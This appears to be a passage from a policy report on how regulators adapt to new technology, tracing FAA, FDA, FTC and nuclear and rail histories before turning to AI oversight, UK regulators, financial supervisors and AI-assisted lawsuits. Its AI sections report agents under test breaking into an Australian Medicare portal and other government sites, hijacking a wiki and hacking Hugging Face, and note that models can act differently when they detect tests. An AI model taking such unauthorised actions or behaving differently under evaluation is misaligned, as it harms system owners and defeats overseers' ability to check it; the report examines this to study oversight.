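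This is mostly a case of drift. The FAA's duty to certify safe aircraft and its power to delegate stayed much the same, while software took over more of the flying and manufacturers increasingly knew things the FAA did not. But the 2005 rule was a deliberate choice, and Congress also encouraged the FAA to delegate more in a law that took effect just over three weeks before the Lion Air crash.

Delegation is defensible. Between March 2009 and the Lion Air crash, accidents on the large US passenger airlines killed one passenger, while the FAA delegated heavily throughout. No regulator could check a modern airliner without relying on the manufacturer's engineers. The problem with the MAX was that the FAA no longer knew which parts most needed its own attention.

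In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on the agency's behalf, and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. These changes concerned aircraft design, but in January 2024 a manufacturing error caused a panel to blow out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had left out four bolts. Nobody was killed. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency's supervision of Boeing's factories had been "too hands-off" and "too focused on paperwork audits", which is close to what the sociologists meant by ceremony.

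### Layering: three drug laws in 56 years

The US drug regulator started with little power and gained more each time its existing powers publicly failed. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned the sale of adulterated and mislabelled medicines across state lines, but it did not require companies to test medicines or get permission to sell them. Officials had to find a bad product on the market and prove their case in court.

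By the 1930s chemists were producing powerful new synthetic drugs, and the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act was badly out of date. A bill to replace it reached Congress in 1933 and made little progress for over four years. In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved a new antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze. The company had not tested whether the mixture was safe, and the law did not require it to. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

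The FDA sent almost all its inspectors and chemists to track the medicine down, and they recovered nearly all that patients had not already taken. The FDA had legal grounds to seize it only because Massengill had labelled it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the FDA could not have seized it.

A law Congress passed in June 1938 required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could go ahead. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more, which kept the deadline from passing. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed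 more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA later counted 17 children born with these defects in the United States, where the company had been giving the drug to doctors for what it called clinical trials.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, but his bill was in trouble until news about thalidomide reached the American public in July 1962. Congress passed the bill by October. Companies now had to show through well-controlled studies that a drug was both safe and effective, and could not sell it until the FDA had explicitly approved it.

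Under the 1938 drug law, a company could eventually sell a new drug even if nobody at the FDA had read its application. The 1962 law made the company wait for approval, so a shortage of reviewers now delayed drugs that patients needed instead of letting bad ones onto the market. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and that patients had lost more than they gained. His estimate is disputed, but long delays were a real problem, and in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The fees increased the agency's capacity but put its independence at some risk.

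Capacity also limited how quickly the FDA could apply the new standard to old drugs. The 1962 law required it to check whether drugs approved since 1938 worked. The FDA was still finishing this review in 1984, and by then it had found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. For over two decades, patients could buy some drugs that would not have met the standard for new ones.

"Layering" fits this history well but not perfectly, because the 1938 law formally repealed the 1906 one. But Congress kept the older bans and the same agency, and added a duty to submit evidence. Of the five requirements of oversight, legal authority came first, then access to information. The 1962 law helped with competence, because a reviewer can judge a controlled trial much better than a collection of doctors' impressions.

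### Conversion: an old consumer law and online privacy

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to stop unfair competition between businesses. In 1938, Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to protect consumers directly. Lawmakers were thinking of things like false advertisements for medicines, but the ban did not name any industry or technology.

Sixty years later, websites were collecting personal information from millions of people, and the United States had no general privacy law. Many sites had published privacy policies, and the FTC reasoned that a company that broke its own policy was deceiving consumers. In 1998 it brought its first internet privacy case, against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages. The FTC alleged that GeoCities had misled its members about what it did with their information. The company settled and agreed to post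 a clear privacy notice.

A company can avoid deceiving anyone by promising nothing, so the FTC also treated careless security that exposed people's data as "unfair". A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere do not outweigh. Wyndham, a hotel group hacked three times, argued that the FTC had no such power over data security, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2015.

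In 2000 a majority of the FTC's commissioners recommended that Congress pass a proper law, but Congress did not. The combination of a broad rule and a blocked legislature led to conversion, which Hacker's scheme predicts but Mahoney and Thelen's does not.

Conversion, or applying an existing power to a new problem, let the FTC act on privacy years before Congress might have agreed on a law. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog have argued that the agency's settlements built up into something like a common law of privacy, which companies' lawyers study to see what is allowed. But an older power usually lacks some provisions that lawmakers would have included in a new one. Under the 1938 wording it relies on, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence. It could impose a $5 billion penalty on Facebook in 2019 only because Facebook had broken the terms of an earlier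 privacy settlement.

Capacity was a problem as well. The FTC told Congress in 2019 that it had about 40 full-time staff working on privacy and data security, while Britain's data protection regulator had about 500 employees. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 101 FTC actions on internet privacy in the ten years to mid-2018. Nearly all ended in settlements, so courts rarely ruled on what the law required.

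A court can also undo what an agency has gained through conversion. For decades the FTC used another part of its statute to recover money for cheated consumers, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the wording did not allow it. An agency that uses an old rule for a new purpose depends on judges continuing to read the rule the same way.

### Displacement: nuclear power and railways

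Lawmakers sometimes decide that an agency is no longer needed or, as with the Atomic Energy Commission, that it is beyond repair. A 1954 law required the commission both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to ensure that the stations were safe. At first it had little to regulate, but by the late 1960s electricity companies were ordering reactors much larger than any in operation, and critics inside and outside the commission complained that it played down safety problems to protect the industry's growth.

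In October 1974, Congress passed a law abolishing the Atomic Energy Commission. Its regulatory staff moved to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975, and its research and promotional work went elsewhere. Of the listed requirements, the split addressed independence. The new body kept much the same legal powers and many of the same people.

Four years later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and shut off cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A valve of the same kind had stuck open at a power station in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had made a similar mistake, but neither the regulator nor the manufacturer had made sure that other stations knew. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that the radiation released would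 have a negligible effect on health. But it wrote that some of the regulator's "old promotional philosophy" had survived the split, and that the agency could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes.

Displacement had quickly removed a conflict of interest, but it had not changed how the staff thought about their work. One would expect something like this from Hannan and Freeman's idea of structural inertia. The regulator made larger changes after the accident, including to operator training and the sharing of information about faults.

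The Interstate Commerce Commission lasted much longer and ended more quietly. Congress created it in 1887 to stop railways from overcharging customers who had no other way to move their goods. Early court decisions left it weak, and in 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to press for its abolition. He wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor" for supervision, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

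Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission stronger powers over railway rates in 1906. Lorries later began to take freight from the railways, which weakened the case for regulating railways. But in 1935 Congress extended the commission's authority to lorries, with the support of the railways and many established haulage firms. A haulier that wanted to serve a new route had to show that the public needed the service, and its competitors could object. For more than forty years, an agency set up to protect customers from monopoly helped to protect established carriers from competition. Economists have often cited the commission as an example of regulatory capture.

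Two laws in 1980 removed most of these controls. In 1995 Congress abolished the commission and, as Lewis notes, gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board within the Department of Transportation. Lewis counts the abolition as a death in his data. By then, competition from road transport already gave most customers much of the protection that the commission was supposed to provide. The board still handles disputes for customers who depend on a single railway.

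### The cases side by side

| Oversight body | Path | Weakest requirements | What prompted the main change | Form | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | Drift | Information, capacity | 346 deaths in two crashes | Kept | Weakened, then partly repaired |
| Food and Drug Administration | Layering | Legal authority | More than 100 deaths in 1937; thalidomide in 1962 | Kept | Much stronger, but slower to approve drugs |
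| Federal Trade Commission (privacy) | Conversion | Power to fine, capacity | Growth of the web, without a single disaster | Kept | Partial |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Displacement | Independence | Distrust of its two conflicting duties | Lost | Passed to a successor, which needed further reform after 1979 |
| Interstate Commerce Commission | Displacement | Independence | Competition from lorries, then deregulation | Lost | Largely unnecessary by the end; a successor does the rest |

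In these five cases, the path an agency took did not determine whether it stayed effective. The FDA and the FAA both kept their form but had opposite results for many years. Legal authority was seldom enough, since the FAA had plenty of it when it approved the 737 MAX. Lawmakers quickly fixed only one requirement, formal independence, by splitting an agency in two, and only an accident revealed how little the split had changed.

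These cases are a poor sample, however. Each illustrates a path clearly, and most are well documented because something went wrong and an official inquiry followed. An agency that prevents a disaster by retraining its staff doesn't prompt such an inquiry, so successful adaptation is probably more common than the table suggests. Danneels similarly criticized Christensen's choice of disruptive technologies. All five agencies are also American. In a country where one party can pass laws easily, legislators might update old rules sooner, and agencies might have less need to stretch them.

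The other reason for caution is that reform usually came only after people had died or nearly died, and it was slow even when experts had seen the problem coming. The drug bill of 1933 became law in 1938. Congress took 26 months after the Lion Air crash to change how the FAA delegates its work, and twenty years to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. Reform was fastest in 1938 and 1962, when a bill was already before Congress and the victims were easy to identify. Online privacy had no comparably visible disaster, and a quarter of a century after the GeoCities case Congress had still not passed a general privacy law.

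## Which parts of oversight does advancing AI weaken?

In most of the earlier cases, an agency fell short on one or two of the five requirements of oversight. Advancing AI makes all five harder to meet. Some of the obstacles are familiar, such as trade secrets and a shortage of skilled staff, and money or a new law could largely fix them. The loss of competence is probably the hardest to repair, because it can remain after a company has disclosed everything it knows.

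### Time and volume

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap between technology and the rules that govern it when the technology changes faster. Faster technological change can widen this gap even when lawmakers work as fast as ever.

Passing laws earlier would help only if lawmakers knew what to put in them. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described this difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can tell what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, so many people and businesses rely on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time traffic and exhaust fumes had become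 the real problems, cities had come to depend on cars.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, makes a similar point about AI. Once a few companies dominate a market, or other systems depend on theirs, the situation may be impossible to reverse, so the timing of a rule matters as much as its content. Paz argues from complex systems theory and offers no data, but the reasoning suggests why speed makes the dilemma worse. Suppose a legislature needs five years to pass a law. It can wait for some evidence of harm and still act in time if a technology takes twenty years to become essential to hospitals and banks, but not if the technology takes three.

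The EU's AI Act shows how long a large law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, about 64 months after the proposal. Negotiation and adoption took 40 of those months, and the phase-in took the other 24. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

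METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents can complete half the time, gives a rough measure of how much the technology changes during such a delay. If the horizon doubles every $D$ days, then over a delay of $T$ days it grows by a factor of

$$G = 2^{T/D}$$

With $D = 207$ days, close to METR's estimate for the period since 2019, the 64 months between the proposal and the first day of enforcement contain a little over nine doublings, so the horizon grows more than 500-fold. If a regulator takes 30 days to review a single model and the horizon doubles every four months, which is much faster, the review lasts about a quarter of the doubling time and the horizon grows by about 19% ($2^{0.25} \approx 1.19$).

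The pacing problem affects lawmaking far more than case-by-case review. A reviewer's information is slightly out of date by the end of the month, whereas a legislator may be drafting rules for systems that nobody will still be using when the rules take effect. But reviewers have to apply the law as it stands, so quick reviews do not make up for an outdated law.

Reviews also stay quick only if the office can keep up with its workload. Suppose an office receives 100 applications a month, the most it can handle. Then AI tools make applications easier to prepare, and companies start sending 120. After a year the office has a backlog of 240, and a new application waits more than ten weeks before anybody opens it. A 30-day review now takes about 103 days in total. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows by about 80% in 103 days, compared with 19% in 30 days. Courts face the same problem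 when AI makes legal filings cheaper to write.

These figures show how dated a rule may become, but task length is a poor proxy for danger. An agent on a computer with no network connection could finish a month of programming without hurting anyone, while a much weaker one with internet access and no safeguards might do damage in minutes. Danger may also rise suddenly. If a model can carry out nine of the ten stages of a cyberattack, its user still needs an expert for the tenth, but a small improvement could remove that need. So the 19% growth during a review could be harmless or very important.

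### Access to information

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without a password and read parts of the portal's internal files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

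| Date in Australia (2026) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security hole | 88 |

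OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days later.

OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October and said OpenAI had delayed reporting the breach because it wanted to understand the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it by email. The company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents misbehaved.

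Kwon's admission matters because oversight bodies usually have a source of information besides the company. A drug regulator, for example, hears about side effects from doctors and patients. In this case, the victim noticed nothing for 83 days, and only the company could have alerted it.

OpenAI did not have to report the incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon as saying that the company had been trying to develop a standard for its "voluntary actions". ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech television report based on Reuters, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they could choose whether to report such incidents and would welcome a legal duty to do so.

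Companies with discretion over what they disclose can also choose to say nothing. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees to do so.

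On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would require companies to report such incidents. The government plans to put the necessary law to parliament in 2027. A parliamentary committee has since recommended that regulators should not be able to use a company's mandatory reports to penalise it, though they could still investigate independently. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that none of the committee's recommendations changes the law by itself.

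A reporting duty would have shortened the delay but not eliminated it, because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed. If OpenAI had emailed the government on 12 August, by which time it had recorded the breach, 54 of the 83 days would still have passed. Better monitoring can help companies notice breaches sooner. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests and that it reported a later hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

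A right to see OpenAI's records would not have been enough either, because a regulator would have needed computing equipment similar to the company's to search them all. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by looking back over what it described as billions of test and training runs. By October its wider review covered about 50 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The company was using AI models running on around 7,000 specialised chips to read the data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

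The government was slow too. Services Australia's staff checked the inbox for security tips once a day and took almost 36 hours to see OpenAI's email. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected security hole but now take about 10 hours. That figure comes from a news aggregator's account, Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and may be only a rough estimate. But if it is even close, checking the inbox once a day is not often enough.

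### Competence

An overseer that has the information still has to understand it. Rost distinguishes six kinds of opacity, or reasons an overseer cannot see what it needs to. The list builds on work by Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three kinds: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical training, and the difficulty of following learning algorithms at scale.

| Kind of opacity | What stands in the way | Rost's example | Would disclosure help? |
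|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The company keeps the information secret | COMPAS, the sentencing tool | Yes |
| Complexity | Staff cannot review so much material | The FDA's AI medical devices, taken together | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn ideas such as fairness into technical specifications | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | Nobody has a reliable way to verify the fact in question | Applying nuclear inspection methods to AI | No |
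| Adversarial | The system's behaviour changes in response to the examination | Tests of frontier models by the UK's AI Security Institute | No |
| Self-referential | The company sets the standard, runs the test and interprets the result | AI companies' voluntary safety commitments | No |

A court order could have removed most of the secrecy around COMPAS, but disclosure helps overseers much less with frontier models. Even if a company hands over the billions of numbers that make up a model and the records of its training, the overseer may still be unable to predict how the model will behave.

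Some people have proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors count centrifuges and look for traces of radioactive material, and they do not need to be better physicists than the people they inspect. But a test of an AI model can show only that it has a dangerous ability, not that it lacks one.

The mathematics of testing explains part of the difficulty. Suppose an agent does something harmful in a fraction $p$ of its runs. The chance that $n$ independent test runs will all be harmless is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

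$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 harmless runs, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about 0.3%. If the true rate were one in ten million, 1,000 test runs would almost certainly produce no incidents, but a billion runs would produce about 100.

This calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use. AI models can behave differently when they detect a test, so even many good results may be weak evidence of how they will behave in real use.

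Even a model's own maker can misjudge it. Gardhouse and her co-authors describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person. Anthropic improved the system, and it did much better in the company's offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Anthropic had every record of its model and had already tested it on the same job. Later models are more capable, but the example shows that success in one place can be a poor guide to success in another.

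Some of the problems in the last three rows of Rost's table are harder to fix than others. A legislature could address self-referential opacity by creating an outside body to set the standards and run the tests, but it cannot order scientists to find a reliable way to verify what a model is unable to do. Rost thinks ordinary reforms, such as more staff or stronger enforcement, could fix most of the weaknesses in current AI oversight.

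Rost also admits that the sample cannot show that more capable AI causes weaker oversight. The newest arrangements cover the most capable systems and may be weak because they are new. The FDA, which has regulated medicines since 1906, has more powers and experience than the UK institute, which opened in 2023.

Rost points out that a regulator can order a shutdown without knowing how a model works inside. But the regulator needs a reason, and a court may later ask whether that reason was good enough. An agency that does not understand the evidence could stop too many systems, or stop none for fear of losing in court.

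### Legal authority

Many safety laws apply when a company puts a product on the market. The EU modelled much of the AI Act on its own product safety laws, which require checks before sale.

Gardhouse and colleagues think this approach is arguably suitable for traditional AI, and even for AI that generates text and images, but agents fit it less well. The Act works best when a system has clear limits at the time of sale, its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and each company in the chain has a well-defined role. An agent can use new tools and adapt its plans long after the sale.

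A company might sell a general office agent built on another company's model. Most of the EU AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and an agent for writing emails and arranging meetings is probably not one. If a school then uses the agent to rank applicants, that use is high-risk because it affects access to education. The school may now have to take on duties that normally belong to the agent's maker, although it knows much less about how the agent works. If something goes wrong, national authorities and the EU's AI Office may first have to work out which of them is responsible for the case.

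Companies may also design their products around the legal categories. Paz argues that a company can avoid the high-risk rules by splitting up a system or relabeling it, without making it any safer. Paz bases this prediction on incentives and does not measure how often it happens.

A law that applies only once a product is sold would miss both the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI had not put the agent behind the Medicare breach on the market, and Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet described it as a "non-public" model in its *Terms of Reference* for a review of the incident. Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were also still under evaluation. European officials disagree about how far the AI Act covers testing.

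Drug law had a similar weakness when thalidomide reached American patients through supposed clinical trials. A 1962 law gave the FDA more control over trials as well as sales. Lawmakers could extend AI rules to testing in the same way, especially for agents with internet access. Deciding which tests to cover would be harder, though, because a clinical trial has patients who can be counted, while an AI company may carry out billions of test runs, almost all of them harmless.

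Criminal law could be a fallback, but hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended. An agent is not a person in law, and OpenAI says the access was unintentional. Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". Head Topics reports that the agent had broken no current law, and that the police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation does not establish that the agent broke no law, since a court might have taken a different view if a case had reached it.

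The Australian government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI model. Prosecutors would then have less need to prove that anyone at the company intended the misconduct. The court would mainly have to decide whether the company had taken adequate precautions. To do so, it would need evidence about the state of AI safety, most of which AI companies hold.

### Independence

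Overseers often rely on AI companies for the access they need to check them. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but only if the developers let it. Rost notes that companies can withdraw access at any time, and that no one is required to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses. An institute in this position has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies, even if none of them threatens to withdraw access. METR likewise accepted redactions when it worked inside Anthropic.

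Overseers' dependence on AI companies for tools is a newer problem. If an overseer needs AI to search 50 petabytes of records, it will probably have to rent a model from the company under investigation or one of its competitors. The company could raise the price or withdraw the service, and its model might miss the same faults its engineers missed. Overseers can build some tools themselves, such as the UK institute's testing software, Inspect. It is free for anyone to use but still needs models and computing power to run.

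The third form of dependence is staffing. The people who know most about frontier models have usually worked at the companies that build them, and may hope to work there again. For example, Anthropic offered a job to one of METR's researchers. Gardhouse's team argues that governments currently struggle to provide the expertise and money needed to oversee agents. One response is to let industry help write the detailed standards, which brings in knowledge that officials lack but may weaken the rules.

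A government's economic hopes can also compromise oversight. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Australia was keen to attract investment from American AI companies while a task force investigated one of them. This need not make the government lenient. In November it promised a regulator that could impose large penalties.

Giving evaluators more access can make their independence harder to protect. Australia's parliamentary committee wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with what Piper Alderman quotes as "employee-like access". They could see far more than an official who waits for an email, but they would work every day among the people they were judging. The FAA's experience with Boeing employees who acted on its behalf shows the risk. Embedded evaluators would be better able to stay independent if they had a public employer,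 a salary that did not come from the company, and a legal right to stay after delivering bad news.

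## How well are older regulators, courts and legislatures coping with AI?

Britain has left AI mostly to the regulators it already had. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI and that none deals with AI alone. Britain is therefore one of the places that should show whether older bodies can absorb AI into their existing work.

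### British regulators

On 4 February 2026 three of these regulators gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces discrimination law, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and Ofcom regulates broadcasting, telecoms and online safety. The transcript is titled *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026).

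The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) was the worst off. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said its budget was £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum it needed for its legal duties, and had not changed since, although she expected a small rise in the coming year. She put the real-terms loss at 35% over ten years. Restoring it would take a budget of about £26 million. The EHRC had also taken on new duties, such as gender pay gap reporting. The government had promised to ask regulators what they would need for AI before it set its spending plans, but Stephenson said it never asked the EHRC.

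She told the committee that the difficulty was "less about powers" and "more about capacity". The EHRC can demand the data behind an AI system that it suspects of discriminating, but using that power costs money. It recently backed an Uber Eats driver who could not have afforded his case himself, and who could not log in to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him.

The other two regulators were better equipped. Ofcom had about 60 AI specialists, and its witness, Andrew Breeze, said it had the resources to keep up, though he called the pace of change its biggest challenge. The ICO was about to gain powers to compel witnesses and to make companies pay for technical reports on their systems. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the ICO told the committee that AI's privacy problems were not "insurmountable under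 the current legislation".

More money would not have solved every problem the witnesses described, however. Ofcom has no power over legal false information unless it harms children. Some AI chatbots and image generators fall outside online safety law or on its edge, and none of the three regulators can stop a company from releasing an AI product. Stephenson also pointed out that live facial recognition was first used in 2016, and that the government was only now looking into how to regulate it.

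The committee's September report put more weight on missing powers. According to its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, British law applies to AI mainly when it is used, so responsibility falls on users rather than designers. Regulators cannot test a system before release. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* adds that the Equality Act covers organisations that serve the public but not dealings between businesses, so it may not apply to the company that built a biased model. The committee asked for a new AI law and a single oversight body with power to punish wrongdoing.

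Stephenson and the committee could both be right. Suppose a developer sells a biased hiring tool to 500 employers. The EHRC can investigate an employer under existing law, and with a larger budget it could investigate more of them. But it might have to investigate them one at a time, because it may have no power over the developer, who could fix the tool for everybody. Giving it that power would reduce the number of investigations needed.

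The regulators themselves preferred better funding and closer cooperation between existing bodies. They have sound reasons, since a body that covers every industry may know little about any of them, but they would also lose work to a single AI regulator. Their independence is also a concern, because the government sets the EHRC's budget and has told the ICO and Ofcom to promote economic growth. The ICO's witness, William Malcolm, said growth and protection need not conflict.

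The UK government's reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights was due by 14 November. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee's inquiry, says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments. Regulators' funding was already a concern under the last Conservative government, which gave them £10 million for AI. A House of Commons committee called that sum "clearly insufficient", Tech Monitor reported.

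### Financial supervisors

Central banks and financial regulators tend to have more money than the EHRC and strong powers to demand records. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, with partners including the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, surveyed how they are coping with AI for its *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The survey covered 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions, according to a forum post, *Agentic AI has gone mainstream but governance has not* (2026).

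Of 130 regulators, 40% were still exploring AI and only 2% had reached the most advanced stage, where AI transforms how an organisation works, according to National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds*. Among financial firms, 40% were in one of the two most advanced stages. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports that only 24% of the regulators collected data on how the industry uses AI, and that 43% had no plans to start within two years.

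The 24% is probably the more worrying result, because a supervisor that doesn't know which banks rely on which models cannot tell how many of them would be in trouble if one model failed. Finding out takes little more than a questionnaire, so most of these authorities seem to lack the information because they have not asked. The stages are less worrying because they are self-reported, and a supervisor that uses little AI itself may still understand what banks do with it.

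Regulators take the danger of AI seriously. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, 59% of regulators and 46% of industry respondents named cyber and operational resilience as a risk. But this concern has evidently not led many regulators to measure AI.

S&P Global also found a growing gap between financial institutions and their supervisors, which it attributed to differences in data, talent, infrastructure and the institutions themselves. Its research ran from December 2025 to March 2026 and included surveys of 148 supervisors and 174 private institutions. The finding is not a fully independent check, because Cambridge's SupTech Lab worked on the survey of supervisors.

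### Lawsuits without lawyers

Courts cannot ignore AI, because they have to deal with whatever complaints people file. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looked for signs that AI had changed who sues in US federal courts. The data covered about 2.8 million civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions.

People suing without a lawyer brought 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 16.9% afterwards. Their share was 22.3% in the last quarter of the data. The average number of cases they brought rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, while the number brought by lawyers fell slightly.

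To find out whether the rise was sudden or gradual, Cohen-Sasson used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend before an event and allows a different one after it. A common form is

$$r_t = a + bt + cD_t + d\,(t - t_0)\,D_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the share of cases without a lawyer in quarter $t$, and $D_t$ is 0 before the event at $t_0$ and 1 afterwards. $c$ measures a sudden jump and $d$ a change in the slope. The jump was about 1.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The slope increased by 0.73 points a quarter, or almost 3 points a year, after 15 years near zero. Controlling for the pandemic made hardly any difference.

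More people learning to use chatbots each month would produce a gradual rise, but so would any other cause that grew slowly after 2022. The rise was also uneven. The share without a lawyer rose from 28% to 36% in civil rights cases, barely moved in intellectual property and fell in immigration.

Nobody recorded which plaintiffs had used AI, so Cohen-Sasson examined the text of 12,842 complaints filed by people without lawyers, in civil rights cases and a mixed group of cases under other federal statutes. AI-written prose tends to have sentences of more even length, a more varied vocabulary and more of the words that chatbots favour. Cohen-Sasson ranked each complaint on these three signs and flagged it if the ranks added up to more than 2.25, as ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 would.

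Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, so the relevant measure is the increase over the earlier rate. That increase was equal to 13.9% of complaints in the plaintiff's own format and 4.3% of those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI prose. The share of complaints that strongly showed all three signs also rose, from 2.1% to 8.3%. This is better evidence than the close correlation between flagged complaints and ChatGPT's user numbers, since two things that both rise for three years will usually correlate.

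The flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse in court. The table compares complaints in the plaintiff's own format from after ChatGPT's release.

| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
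| Plaintiff won, where the records show a clear winner | 6.4% (3 of 47) | 8.4% (28 of 333) |

Three wins are far too few to show a difference in win rates. The evidence for a gap in dismissals is stronger, and Cohen-Sasson suggests several possible reasons. Federal judges look for plausible facts, but a chatbot may supply citations more readily than facts. People may now file weak claims that they would once have abandoned because the paperwork was too hard. A chatbot that agrees with its user may also convince them that a poor case is a good one. The data cannot show which of these explanations are correct.

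The study also cannot establish that AI caused the rise in lawsuits. The extra cases are about 35% of all those now brought without a lawyer, so the flagged complaints would account for less than half of the increase even if none of those plaintiffs would otherwise have sued. The rest of the increase may involve AI use that leaves no trace in the text, or have nothing to do with AI. Many recent cases are still open, so the overall outcomes could change as they finish. The data exclude state courts, which handle most American lawsuits brought without lawyers.

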